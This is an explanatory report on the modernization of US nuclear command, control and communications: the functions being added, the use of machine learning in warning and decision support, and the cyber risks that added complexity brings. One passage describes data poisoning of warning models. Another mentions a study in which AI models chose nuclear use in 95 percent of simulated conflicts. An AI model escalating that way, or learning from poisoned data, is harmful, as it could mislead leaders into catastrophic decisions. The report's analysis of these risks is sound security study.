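# Added Functions and Cybersecurity in Nuclear Command and Control Systems

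## What nuclear command and control does, and why it is being replaced

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which a state directs its nuclear forces. It warns of an attack, lets leaders confer and decide, and carries their orders to the crews who would launch the weapons. Nuclear-armed states are replacing old NC3 equipment with software and networks that can do more. Each added function tends to bring more code, connections and suppliers, which create more places for flaws and more ways for an attacker to reach them. Hays and Miniero (2024), in *Modernizing Space-Based Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, write that digital interfaces and networks will give satellites new capabilities but also "open more threat vectors", or routes for attack.

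The United States publishes more about its NC3 than any other nuclear-armed state, so most of the public evidence on this trade-off concerns American equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Nobody designed these systems as a whole, and *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) traces their growth from a 1950s line of Arctic radars for detecting Soviet bombers, through the missile-warning radars of 1961 and the warning satellites of the 1970s, to the last significant upgrade in the 1980s. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command that operates the nuclear forces, took responsibility for the entire NC3 enterprise only in 2018.

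### From a warning to an order

The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, a public statement of US nuclear policy, names five essential functions of nuclear command and control: detecting and characterizing an attack, adapting nuclear plans, convening decision-makers, receiving and executing the president's orders, and managing and directing the forces.

Intercontinental ballistic missiles fired at the United States by an adversary would arrive in less than thirty minutes. Space-Based Infrared System satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines within minutes of lift-off. After the engines burn out, ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom track the missiles. A processing system called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment merges the satellite and radar data so that officers can judge whether an attack is under way.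 The military calls this use of two independent sources based on different physical principles "dual phenomenology". Radar can help officers identify false alarms from infrared sensors, which may register sunlight reflected off high cloud as a rocket plume, because the reflection leaves no radar track.

If the warning appears credible, officers bring the president into a conference with the secretary of defense and senior commanders. The National Military Command Center in the Pentagon is the main hub for the conference, and other command posts, some of them aircraft, serve as alternatives. The participants discuss strike options prepared under the planning function, which planners can adapt to the situation if there is time. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Once the president has chosen an option, a command post puts the decision into a short coded order called an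 Emergency Action Message and transmits it over several routes, including land lines, hardened satellites and relay aircraft that can reach submerged submarines. Crews in the missile fields, submarines and bombers check that the message is authentic and then carry out the order.

The remaining function, force management, covers the training, maintenance and deployment that ensure a competent crew is ready to receive an order. Pentagon documents do not always divide the work in the same way. A 2020 handbook, for example, starts with "situation monitoring" and separates force direction from force management. Cortino and Murphy expect the divisions to blur in a crisis, when officers must work quickly with conflicting data.

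Only part of this system has to survive a nuclear attack. The Pentagon divides the architecture into a broad layer for day-to-day operations and crisis management and a "thin line", the minimum part of US NC3 that must connect the president to the forces in every threat environment, including during and after a nuclear attack. The distinction matters for cybersecurity as much as for protection against blast and radiation, because the thin line has no fallback. An intruder who disables a planning tool in the broad layer causes trouble, perhaps serious trouble, but the United States can still retaliate.

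### Two ways to fail

US nuclear forces must meet what officials call the always/never requirement. The weapons must always work when the president properly orders their use, and nobody must ever be able to use them without such an order, whether by accident, theft or deception.

Preventing improper launches can conflict with ensuring that proper ones go ahead. Requiring a second officer's agreement, a matching code or an open lock helps stop an improper launch, but each safeguard can also block a proper one. A spare communications route makes a real order more likely to get through, but it also adds a route by which a forged order could arrive. Cortino and Murphy call this a difficult balance of opposed outcomes. Larsen (2020) explains that neither goal can simply be sacrificed to the other, because deterrence depends on leaders who know what is happening, decide in time and can reach their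 forces. An adversary who doubts any of this has less reason to hold back.

An attacker might block a real order, so that crews receive nothing or receive something they must reject as invalid. An attacker might also forge an order that passes the crews' checks, or tamper with sensor data to create a false warning. If that warning persuades a president that missiles are on the way, any resulting launch order is formally authentic, and the crews would be right to obey it. Protecting the launch codes would not prevent this, so the sensors and the conference lines need as much protection as the last link to the silo.

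A cyberattack needs a vulnerability, an access path and a payload. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in hardware, software or procedure that an attacker can use. An *access path* is the route by which the attacker reaches it, such as a network connection, a radio receiver, a technician's laptop or a chip altered before delivery. The *payload* is what the attacker then uses inside the system, such as a few lines of code that delete certain messages. A badly flawed computer is fairly safe if no attacker can reach it, and isolation has kept attackers from reaching many of the flaws in the old NC3 equipment.

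Specialists also sort the harm by what happens to the data. *Confidentiality* means that only authorized people can read the data, *integrity* means that nobody has altered or forged them, and *availability* means that they arrive when someone needs them. Availability roughly corresponds to "always" and integrity to "never", since jamming a link blocks an order and forging a message creates a false one. But an attacker can also block an order by corrupting it, because the crew will discard a message that fails its check. And a terminal that rejects every slightly doubtful message protects integrity but reduces availability somewhat. Losses of confidentiality do slower damage. Stolen war plans or submarine positions do not launch a weapon, but an adversary could use them to decide where to strike first.

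### Why the old equipment has to go

The best-known example of ageing equipment in US nuclear command and control is the 8-inch floppy disk. The Strategic Automated Command and Control System, which helps to coordinate US missiles, bombers and tanker aircraft, stored its data on these disks and ran on an IBM Series/1, a computer designed in the 1970s. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, drew attention to the system in a 2016 review of ageing federal computers. The Air Force replaced the disks with solid-state storage in 2019 but left the rest of the system in service. The disks had worked, but keeping them in use meant finding parts and skilled repairers for a machine that IBM had stopped selling decades earlier.

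Much of NC3 has had the same problem on a larger scale. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear C3 Upgrade Tops Modernization Priority List* dates parts of the architecture to the 1960s. It reports that General John Hyten, then the commander of STRATCOM, told Congress that the architecture was "robust, resilient, and ancient" and very hard to replace. His predecessor, Admiral Cecil Haney, had said that the system still met its purpose "but risk to mission success is increasing" (quoted in Dunnmon 2016).

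The most concrete recent evidence comes from Davis (2026), *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces*, Senate testimony by the general in charge of the Air Force's missiles and bombers. ("Department of War" has been a secondary name for the Department of Defense since September 2025.) His command has four E-4Bs, converted Boeing 747s that would serve as flying command posts if an attack destroyed the command centres on the ground. Manufacturers have stopped making many of the parts, overhauls are taking longer and longer, and the Air Force has been recovering unused components from a retired NASA 747. The Air Force has also filled an average of 80 percent of the posts in ten nuclear career fields that Davis considers critical, although he attributes part of the gap to newly funded positions.

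Satellites age differently because technicians can't service them in orbit. The hardened communications satellites now in use, the Advanced Extremely High Frequency constellation, were first launched in 2010, and the Space-Based Infrared System followed in 2011. Both are much newer than the E-4B, whose original version entered service in the 1970s, but the Space Force is already developing successors to both satellite systems.

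The command system is being replaced partly because of its age and partly because the satellites that carry warnings and orders have become targets. US intelligence assessments summarized by the Congressional Research Service describe Russian and Chinese systems that could disrupt or destroy American satellites, and US officials have singled out Russia's work on a space-based nuclear capability. In House testimony for the Air Force, Gebara (2026) lists adversaries' advances in space, cyber, and conventional strike capabilities among the reasons for rebuilding the nuclear forces and their command system. One response is to spread missile warning over many satellites in lower orbits. Another, which Davis reports is in development, is a digital communications network that does not depend on space.

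Another reason for replacement is the kind of war that planners have in mind. Harvey (2024) argues in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, a paper first circulated in 2019, that a president now needs much more varied and extensive information and decision support than in the Cold War. He would first repair the inherited system, including the thin line, for the Cold War scenarios that remain possible. He would then develop a concept and architecture for "modern" nuclear conflict, to be fielded over ten to fifteen years. The 2022 review also treats limited nuclear use as a serious concern and cites the W76-2, a low-yield submarine warhead, as a valuable means of deterring it. In a limited war, a president might have to consult, reconsider and issue new orders over days, which requires more of the system than sending one message in the first half hour.

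These reasons don't all justify the same replacement. A shortage of spare parts justifies new equipment, but that equipment could do the same job as the old. Even then, the security problem would change, because industry no longer makes the old kind of processors and software and the new equipment would contain modern ones. Threats to satellites justify adding more routes for the same messages. The prospect of limited nuclear war justifies a system that does substantially more. Official testimony, given by witnesses who are asking Congress for money, tends to present all these reasons as one case for modernization. The salvaged 747 parts, for example, are good evidence that the E-4B needs a successor, but they don't help determine how much the successor's computers should be able to do.

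### The programmes and their cost

The Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025) estimates that command, control, communications and early warning will cost $154 billion over ten years. About half of that, $78 billion, is for early warning, with $41 billion for communications and $35 billion for command and control. Modernization accounts for $79 billion of the total, and operating and sustaining the systems accounts for the other $75 billion or so. New plans for many more missile-warning and tracking satellites have helped raise the modernization figure. The Cipher Brief's *Inside the Pentagon's High-Stakes Nuclear Overhaul* mistakenly gives the full $154 billion as the cost of the "recapitalization", which is nearly double the modernization cost.

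The projection assumes that every programme stays within its budget, which weapons programmes rarely do. The Budget Office allows a further $129 billion for overruns across all nuclear forces but does not say how much of that is for NC3. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Government Accountability Office's 2025 review of weapons programmes also points to possible cost and schedule problems in some NC3 systems.

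The table lists the main replacements. Most of the amounts come from the Arms Control Association's *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request*, which compares the fiscal 2027 request with the year before. The 2026 figure for the E-130J is the amount requested, as reported by the Congressional Research Service.

| In service now | Replacement | Status in 2026 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request |
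|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space-Based Infrared System (missile warning) | Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared | First launch planned for 2026, after a delay | $1.4 billion (geosynchronous satellites only) | $1.5 billion (geosynchronous satellites only) |
| Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites (hardened communications) | Evolved Strategic SATCOM | In development | $1.1 billion | $2.0 billion |
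| E-4B (airborne command centre) | E-4C Survivable Airborne Operations Center | Four Boeing 747-8s in conversion; first delivery expected in the early 2030s | $1.8 billion | $2.2 billion |
| E-6B, as relay to submarines | E-130J Phoenix II | In development; upgrades will keep the E-6B flying until fiscal 2038 | $1.2 billion | – |
| E-6B, as airborne command post | Looking Glass-Next | Air Force began consulting industry after a December 2025 announcement | – | – |

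A budget request does not guarantee funding, and some of these plans are still changing. The 2027 request contains no money for two missile-warning satellites in polar orbit, although in May 2026 Cortino and Murphy still listed a 2028 launch date for them. The E-4C looks more settled. The Cipher Brief reports that Davis told senators the $13 billion programme had full funding in the 2027 budget. The Department of War's *War Department's $1.5 Trillion Budget Proposal Includes Sizable Nuclear Triad Investment* puts the 2027 request for the whole nuclear force (missiles, submarines, bombers and NC3) at $71 billion.

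The Air Force has already completed a smaller upgrade, to the emergency communications equipment in its Minuteman missile launch centres, and is planning the next replacement. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Starting to Ramp Up Development of New NC3 Aircraft*, budget documents specify that the new command aircraft, Looking Glass-Next, will withstand nuclear and electromagnetic effects, and that its communications and planning tools will run on "modern information technology infrastructure". They also call for a modular open design, with standard interfaces that let the Air Force swap or add components later without rebuilding the system.

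## The functions that planners want to add

A modular design lets the Air Force add functions later. Planners already want faster planning, better links to bomber crews, conferences that include allies, warning from many more sensors, earlier notice of failing parts, and software that helps leaders compare their options. Harvey, a former Pentagon official for nuclear programmes, gives one of the fullest public arguments for expanding the system, starting with what a president would ask.

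### From a multiple-choice test to an essay

Harvey writes that the Cold War command system prepared the president for a "multiple choice test" on which major attack option to execute. He lists just four accompanying questions: where the attack came from and how large it was, whether the president should leave Washington, what waiting for the warheads to land would mean for US forces and a later response, and which of four retaliatory strikes the advisers recommended.

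Harvey lists sixteen things a president would want to know in a limited nuclear exchange, and calls this the "essay test". They include whether the launch was an accident, how the conventional war is going, whether missile defences stopped some of the warheads, how many innocent people a nuclear response would kill, and whether a conventional or cyber response would do instead. The president would also want to know what the attacker and the allies are saying, and how anybody knows that the information is accurate.

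The list is longer because Harvey now expects a nuclear war to begin differently. Many Cold War planners assumed that a conventional war in Europe or Asia would leave the United States relatively unscathed, with its command system intact when the fighting turned nuclear. Harvey expects cyberattacks, sabotage, strikes on satellites and long-range conventional strikes to come first, and to blend together in ways that are hard to interpret. A president could then face a small nuclear strike, perhaps a high-altitude detonation that kills few people, with a command system that is already failing. That president would need more information than a Cold War president did, but would have fewer working links to get it.

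Much of what Harvey asks for would make it easier *not* to launch. The old system needed little bandwidth because its designers optimized it for sending a launch order within minutes. A president who wants to hold back needs more from the system: evidence that a launch was accidental, a line to the adversary's leader, a damage estimate good enough to show that the country can wait, and a way to call bombers home. A president with none of these has only a few large strikes to choose from and very little time. So a simple system isn't necessarily cautious, and anyone who wants to cut functions has to say which of these a president should do without.

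The sixteen questions are Harvey's judgement of what a president would ask. He doesn't show which answers would change a decision, and an attack that arrives in under thirty minutes leaves no time for most of the questions. His case is good for a limited war that lasts for days but much weaker for a massive surprise attack, for which he would repair the inherited system anyway.

Harvey thinks cyberattack may be the most demanding of the new threats, and he lists "We don't really know!" among the common expert views on the system's resilience. He recommends designing the system on the assumption that intruders are already inside, and keeping a permanent team of friendly hackers attacking it to find its weak points. Although he advocates many more functions, he also suggests studying a bare-bones command system that would stay secret and entirely offline until an emergency. He warns that this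 option has serious downsides.

### What each function would need

**Conferencing** is central to Harvey's design. Leaders would need secure voice, video and data wherever the president is, with a quality that Harvey compares to a fast internet connection. Conferences might include allies and possibly adversaries as well as the usual commanders. The links would have to work through an electromagnetic pulse and through the radio blackout and signal flicker that nuclear explosions cause in the atmosphere. Software would automatically switch between links and quickly add or drop participants. Split responsibility complicates all this, because the White House manages its own crisis communications while the Pentagon generally operates, maintains and modernizes them.

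If an intruder corrupted the conferencing software, the system would fail to convene decision-makers properly, and they might not notice. They would be more likely to overlook a missing general or a convincing fake of an ally's voice than a dead line.

**Fused warning** already exists in the sense that officers merge satellite and radar data. The new proposals would add more sources and have software do more of the sorting. NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, uses a system called Pathfinder. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), it combines military, commercial and government data from more than 300 sensors, previously held in separate systems. According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial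 technology, has announced plans for software to find connections that analysts might miss across satellite, radar and intelligence data.

Agahi also describes narrower tools. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software judges whether an object is likely to be a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with the signatures of known missiles, or identify a faulty sensor from its unusual readings. All of these tools need live sensor data and a library of past launches or normal readings. If either is corrupted, detecting and characterizing an attack becomes less reliable, and the damage could be worse than losing one sensor. The requirement that two independent kinds of sensor agree protects against a fault in either, but a program that processes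 both kinds of data can introduce the same error into both.

**Decision support** software is already part of modern NC3, according to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a guide that draws on open sources because much of the subject is secret. When a sensor reports a launch, software calculates each weapon's path, likely impact point and time to target. Other programs track the readiness of the forces without anyone polling the units, present leaders with options and their consequences, and let commanders test "what if" cases. The next step would be software that recommends courses of action. STRATCOM wants this kind of help because missile flight times leave people so little time to think.

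Recommendation tools need current data on US forces, intelligence on the adversary's forces and some model of how the adversary behaves. A corrupted readiness report or casualty estimate would undermine decision-making and might not look wrong to anyone in the conference. Saltini and colleagues also mention software that composes an Emergency Action Message once a human has decided. This software does much less than the recommendation tools but is much closer to the weapons, and a fault in it would affect how orders are sent and executed.

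**Faster replanning** has official backing, since the 2022 review names adaptive planning as an essential function. Planners can already adapt prepared strike options when there is time. Older planning software relied on fixed flight profiles and predetermined logistics, but Saltini and colleagues expect AI tools to generate, compare and reprioritize options continuously as intelligence arrives. Continuous replanning would help against moving targets, and could spare a president from choosing a large strike only because no small one was ready.

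This function would require a continual supply of new intelligence to the target databases, which creates a risk that a valid plan will contain a wrong target. Crews check that an order is authentic, but they cannot check whether the plan's coordinates are those of a missile base.

**Links to bombers in flight** matter because a bomber, unlike a ballistic missile, can act on new instructions after it has set off for its target. Harvey wants two-way communications so that the president can recall bombers before a strike and receive damage assessments after one. He doesn't ask for retargeting in flight, but the same links could support it. Retargeting would be more complex than a recall, which is a short message with one meaning. The aircraft would need to receive coordinates, a route and perhaps new weapon settings, and would need software that accepts them. The president could then adjust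 a strike if the war changed during a flight of many hours. If the links were corrupted, a forged recall could stop a strike that the president wants, or a blocked recall could let a cancelled strike go ahead.

**Damage reports** go from crews to the leadership. They would help show what an American strike did. This affects whether a limited war stops, because a president who wrongly believes that a target survived may order a second strike on it. The reports require transmitters that still work after nuclear explosions and software that matches each report to the plan. False reports would mislead both the planners and the president.

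**Predictive maintenance**, a part of force management, means replacing parts just before they fail. The Air Force may have to keep its Minuteman III missiles in service until they are 66 or even 80 years old, and their maintenance depends on data in about 60 disconnected systems. The Air Force wants one AI interface for all of this data, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging nuclear missiles*. Software could also learn from the pooled data which readings tend to precede a breakdown. Bad data would lead technicians to waste parts or take missiles off alert for unnecessary repairs, and stolen data could show an adversary which missiles were least ready.

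### Machine learning as one more function

Nearly all of these functions can exist with or without machine learning. In a conventional program, a programmer writes the rules, such as one that raises an alert for an object above a certain temperature on a ballistic path. In machine learning, developers supply examples, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called *parameters*, until its outputs fit the examples. The finished model applies those numbers to new data. Lin (2025), a Stanford researcher who has written on cyber threats to nuclear weapons, stresses in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that machine learning is still a way of programming a computer, so it could be used anywhere in the nuclear enterprise that already uses computers.

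Mishra and Reiner write that AI has been part of nuclear systems for decades. That is true of rule-based programs, such as those that identify a missile's launch and trajectory for human operators to check. Planners have historically preferred software whose reasoning people can follow and verify, so despite this long history they have little experience with newer kinds of models.

Those models are hard to inspect. An engineer can read a written rule and ask what it would do in an odd case. A trained model's "rules" lie in its parameters, which number in the billions or trillions for modern language models, and Lin points out that people who examine them generally can't turn them back into anything comprehensible. If a trained warning program mistakes sunlight on a cloud for a rocket plume, its developers may not find out why, and then they can't be sure that a retrained version won't repeat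 the mistake in slightly different light.

That leaves testing by example, which requires a very large number of cases. If a program gets through *n* independent test cases without an error, a tester can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. To show a false-alarm rate under one in a million, the tester therefore needs about three million error-free cases, all representative of what the sensors will encounter in use. Even with a low error rate, most alarms can be false if attacks are rare enough. A program that examines 1,000 harmless rocket launches a year and mistakes one in a thousand for an attack raises, on average, one false alarm a year. If a real attack comes once in a century, about 99 percent of the program's alarms are false. The same calculations apply to conventional software and to human officers, but someone who can read the rules can also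 reason about cases that nobody has tested.

The problem is worse for missed attacks, because no country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack. Developers have to train a warning model on missile tests, space launches, conventional missiles and simulations, so the model learns what the simulation's designers thought an attack would look like. An adversary planning a surprise has good reason to attack differently. Mishra and Reiner note that even ordinary military training data is scarce compared with commercial data.

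Attackers can also introduce bad data deliberately. In *data poisoning*, they corrupt the examples from which a model learns, perhaps so that it treats one type of launch as harmless. The corruption is then stored in parameters that nobody can read. Attackers can also feed misleading inputs to the finished model, such as a decoy built to resemble what the model was trained to recognize. Shaw, Williams and colleagues interviewed 32 experts on nuclear security and technology for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (2025), and they include poisoning among the new weaknesses. They report a concern among their advisers that keeping a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient", because the same technologies can corrupt the information on which the human decides.

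### What STRATCOM has said it will do

Official language has changed quickly. Mishra and Reiner point out that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI and promised only new technologies for displaying information and analysing data. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then commander of STRATCOM, told the Senate that STRATCOM would use AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Saltini and colleagues note that Cotton's posture statement was STRATCOM's first with a section on NC3 and AI. It described AI as central to modernizing NC3, for collecting and processing data, sharing information rapidly with allies and supporting decisions.

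In the same testimony, Cotton said that STRATCOM still needs advanced platforms that work across several levels of secrecy and data scientists who know AI. STRATCOM sees digital engineering, in which designers first build and test a system as a computer model, as a possible way to bring machine learning into the nuclear architecture. Cotton also specified that AI stays subordinate to human authority and that a human remains "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions. *War Department Continues Nuclear Modernization* (Vergun, 2025) reports that in September 2025 Major General Brandon Parker, STRATCOM's director of global operations, said modernized NC3 would incorporate data analytics, automation, machine learning and AI to aid operators.

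These are statements of intent, and analysts disagree about how far planners have acted on them. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that the integration of cutting-edge AI has already begun. Part of their evidence is the work that OpenAI and Anthropic have done with the US nuclear laboratories. That work isn't strong evidence of integration, because evaluating a model's knowledge of nuclear matters doesn't put the model into the command system.

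Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's early AI projects, takes the opposite view. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, he wrote that no evidence showed any nuclear state intending to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. That is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony from six months earlier, which Shanahan quotes in the same article. He may have been thinking of the systems closest to a launch decision.

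Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that, as of June 2026, AI for nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, other operations and office work, although some progress continued, including on AI for NC3 cybersecurity. The Defense Innovation Unit's plan for fused warning data suggests that the gap between nuclear operations and these other uses may be narrowing, at least for threat analysis. On the public evidence, STRATCOM clearly wants machine learning in NC3, but hardly anyone outside can say which parts of the system use it.

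### Lin's conditions, tried on maintenance and on warning

AI could be used almost anywhere in the nuclear enterprise, so Lin tries to sort its uses by risk. They range from letting a computer decide to launch, which is absurd and which nobody seriously proposes, to auto-complete in a staff officer's word processor, which is harmless. For the uses in between, he offers six conditions, each of which makes a use less risky. The table applies them to the most mundane and the most sensitive of the requested functions.

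| Lin's condition | Predictive maintenance | Attack warning |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Mostly: an error wastes a part or delays a repair | No: an error could help start a nuclear war or leave a real attack unanswered |
| Commercial experience | Yes: companies use similar software on aircraft and machinery | Little: companies combine sensor data, but not to recognize a nuclear attack |
| Time for human review | Usually days or weeks | Minutes |
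| Clear ground truth | Yes: technicians can examine the part | Partly: a launch happened or it didn't, but nobody can measure intent |
| Separability from the rest of the system | Yes, if technicians keep their old schedules and skills | Only if officers can still read the satellites and radars without it |
| Remedies for failure | Good: inspect, repair or use another missile | Limited: officers can cancel an alarm, but not a missile launched because of it |

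Maintenance is a low-stakes use, and Lin himself recommends it as a place to gain experience. The Air Force has been doing so for some time, and in 2023 it chose an AI-enabled predictive maintenance program as its official system of record. An error about a single valve is a nuisance, but if a faulty update wrongly marks the same valve as defective in hundreds of missiles, the Air Force could temporarily lose a good part of its alert force. The stakes therefore stay low only if someone notices that the software is suddenly flagging an unusual number of valves.

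Attack warning fails every condition, wholly or in part. Lin's example is a false alarm in November 1979, when a training tape ended up in an operational warning computer. A realistic training tape contains the sensor data that a real attack would produce. Lin concludes that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, and that finding the mistake required someone who could look outside those data.

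How far this holds depends on where the software gets its data. A program that receives only the combined picture in the command centre could not tell a realistic exercise from a war. A program with its own line to each radar and satellite station might have detected that the stations were reporting nothing. The 1979 case is therefore partly about how the software is connected to the sensors, and it makes separability seem more important than its place near the end of Lin's list suggests.

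"Attack warning" is also too broad a category to test as a whole. The program that spots a failing sensor belongs to the warning system, but it does nearly as well on the test as maintenance software because technicians can check the sensor, most of the work happens in peacetime, and officers can switch the program off. Northrop Grumman's filter for false tracks falls in between, since developers can check it against known launches but officers would have little time during an attack to question what it had filtered out. Software that judges whether a launch is hostile would fail almost every part of the test. Agahi writes that AI may detect a launch well but still lack the political and military context needed to tell whether it is a genuine threat.

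Lin says that his six conditions have no common scale and that decision-makers should look at how many of them a use meets. But a use might meet five and fail only the condition on stakes, which would not be reassuring if the stakes were a nuclear war. It seems better to let the stakes determine how strictly to apply the other five.

The stakes depend partly on the weapons, because a program with a given error rate is safer in a country whose leaders can wait an hour before acting on its warnings. Missiles in silos put a president under pressure to launch before incoming warheads arrive, so a false alarm is more dangerous for a state that relies on them. Lin observes that removing such missiles would reduce this danger, whatever software the state uses. Harvey would keep them, but he points out that submarines already give the president a real option to wait out an attack, and that missile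 defences could provide more time against a small one.

Some uses of AI could strengthen the "never" side of the always/never requirement. The Pentagon continuously evaluates people who work with nuclear weapons for signs of unreliability, such as money troubles, misconduct or drug misuse. Lin suggests that AI could flag worrying items for a human to review, and could help confirm the identity of people entering a secure site, for example from the way they walk. Errors would be unpleasant for the person wrongly flagged, but a supervisor would normally have time to correct them.

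### Predicting the enemy, and trusting the prediction

Decision support is the most disputed of these functions. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to use AI to model how adversaries would react to American strikes. In his example, planners are considering destroying a Chinese naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons. A model that contains profiles of Chinese leaders, their assumed aims and the current forces on all sides might give a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 percent chance of no response, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on the Guam base and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii. After a Chinese nuclear strike, a commander could ask the model which US response would be most likely to end the war. Humans would still decide, with the model as one input. Peters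 concludes that it is irresponsible not to use AI models if they can predict such reactions better than people can.

Hardly anyone would reject that conditional statement, but it is hard to find out whether its condition is true. Nobody has fought a nuclear war with China, so there is no record for checking whether outcomes forecast at 10 percent happen a tenth of the time. By Lin's standard, this use lacks ground truth, and he singles out judging intent as a poor task for AI. Developers could test a model on past conventional crises, and a good result would be some evidence that its forecasts are reliable, but Peters himself describes nuclear strategy as a matter of "largely unprecedented contingencies".

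The best defense of Peters's proposal is that human planners have the same problem. They already guess how Beijing would react, often without stating a probability that anyone can challenge afterwards. A model makes its estimate explicit, and planners can vary the assumptions to see what changes. But a figure of 10 percent on a screen tends to look like a measurement, even though it is an estimate. Peters also mentions a King's College London study in which AI used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated conflicts. The models were playing the leaders rather than forecasting their decisions, so the study doesn't directly test his proposal. Still, a model that escalates so readily might also predict that real leaders would.

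Shanahan worries mainly about what happens to such outputs once they enter the system. He thinks governments can fairly easily forbid a machine to launch, but that it is much harder to prevent false confidence in the information leaders receive. Suppose an image-recognition program in a conventional intelligence system misidentifies some lorries as mobile missile launchers. A language model repeats the count in a daily summary. Another program classifies the summary as evidence that the adversary is dispersing its missiles, and officers see what looks like agreement among several sources. The president hears of the dispersal as established fact and makes the decision personally, as policy requires.

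Errors spread through intelligence systems long before AI, and Shanahan concedes that some of the effects might not differ much from the past. He gives two reasons to expect worse. People tend to defer to a machine's answer (*automation bias*), especially when they are stressed or short of time. The AI programs may also be outside the nuclear system, in surveillance, conventional weapons or office software, so that the people advising the president don't know that AI has influenced the information they are using. He adds that no simulation can represent the whole enterprise in a real crisis, and that exercises help but cannot settle the question.

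Lin agrees with much of this. He describes a fully automated chain from the sensors to a confident recommendation, which would technically satisfy a promise to keep a human in the loop even though the leader would have no other basis for a decision. But Lin would examine one application at a time, while Shanahan thinks the danger comes from many applications acting on each other. If Shanahan is right, a reviewer could approve each program under Lin's conditions and the combined system could still be misleading.

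Supporters of wider use can answer that the present arrangements also have failings. Agahi says that analysts may be unable to process the growing volume of satellite, radar and intelligence data quickly enough in a crisis. A real warning could get lost in it. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command, Control, and Communications Systems*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, suggests that faster processing could give decision-makers more time. Shaw and colleagues list greater confidence in warnings among the main opportunities, and they argue that modernization should emphasize innovation instead of replacing Cold War systems with newer versions.

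Better warning would be a gain, but extra time for the president is less certain. Minutes saved in analysis help a president only if the procedure leaves them for deliberation. They could equally lead to a faster launch, or to an expectation that the president will answer sooner. Cotton's testimony uses the word "accelerate", and Shanahan expects that greatly accelerating nuclear decisions would do more harm than good.

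The quality of the intelligence that AI analyses also matters. During the 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran, the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, which greatly shortened the targeting process. On February 28, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi treats the strike as a warning about relying on AI assessments without properly verifying the intelligence behind them.

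Shanahan sees clear value and little risk in using AI for warhead design, weapon safety and scientific research. But in September 2025 he wrote that language models were too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that informs nuclear decisions. Models have become much more capable since then, which weakens his objection about brittleness but not the one about opacity.

Shanahan asks US leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options. He also wants studies of how AI in conventional systems could influence a nuclear decision, covering both the most likely routes and the most dangerous ones. Disclosure would take little effort, but a president who learns that AI helped write a report still won't know how far to discount it. Someone has to work that out in peacetime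 because, as he points out, there may be no time to ask in a crisis.

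## How added functions create vulnerabilities

Faster planning, richer conferences and links to bombers all need software, and that software creates most of their security risk. Lin (2021) explains in *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* that, with any given generation of programming tools, a system that does more needs a more complex design and more code. A more complex system generally has more places for flaws and is harder to evaluate, so reviewers are less likely to find the flaws before an attacker does. Lin expects the modernized NC3 system to be functionally more complex than the one it replaces, and thinks the added complexity will increase its vulnerability at least as much as its new network connections will.

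### What one new function adds

Retargeting a bomber in flight requires more code than recalling it. For a recall, the aircraft's software has to do little more than check that the message is genuine and show it to the crew. For retargeting, the software also has to unpack a longer message of variable length, reject impossible coordinates and handle a message whose second half never arrives. The radio has to pass data to the navigation computer and the weapon, which may never have accepted data from it before. The command post needs a matching program to compose the message, and that program needs a connection to the target database.

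Programmers can make mistakes in any of this. They might forget to check the length of an incoming message, so that an overlong one overwrites other data in the computer's memory. Attackers have long used this mistake to take control of machines. Programmers can also correctly implement a flawed design. For example, when retargeting orders are added to a system that previously sent only recalls, someone must decide which message the crew should obey if the two arrive in the wrong sequence.

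The one exception Lin allows is that better programming tools can provide the same function with simpler code, as happened when compilers let programmers write in readable languages instead of machine instructions. A language that checks message lengths automatically would prevent the overlong-message mistake however many functions the aircraft had, but it would not resolve the conflict between the recall and the retargeting order. Lin thinks tools can keep added functions from adding complexity only as long as the tools keep improving.

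Added functions also make hardware more complex. Sandia (2005), the national laboratory that engineers much of the electronics in US nuclear weapons, reported that the second version of a digital controller for the W76-1 warhead needed 44 percent more logic gates, the elementary switches on a chip, because of added functions. Sandia's engineers countered the added complexity with better technology and lessons from earlier work. The extra gates therefore need not have caused a proportional increase in flaws, but the engineers had to work harder to avoid them.

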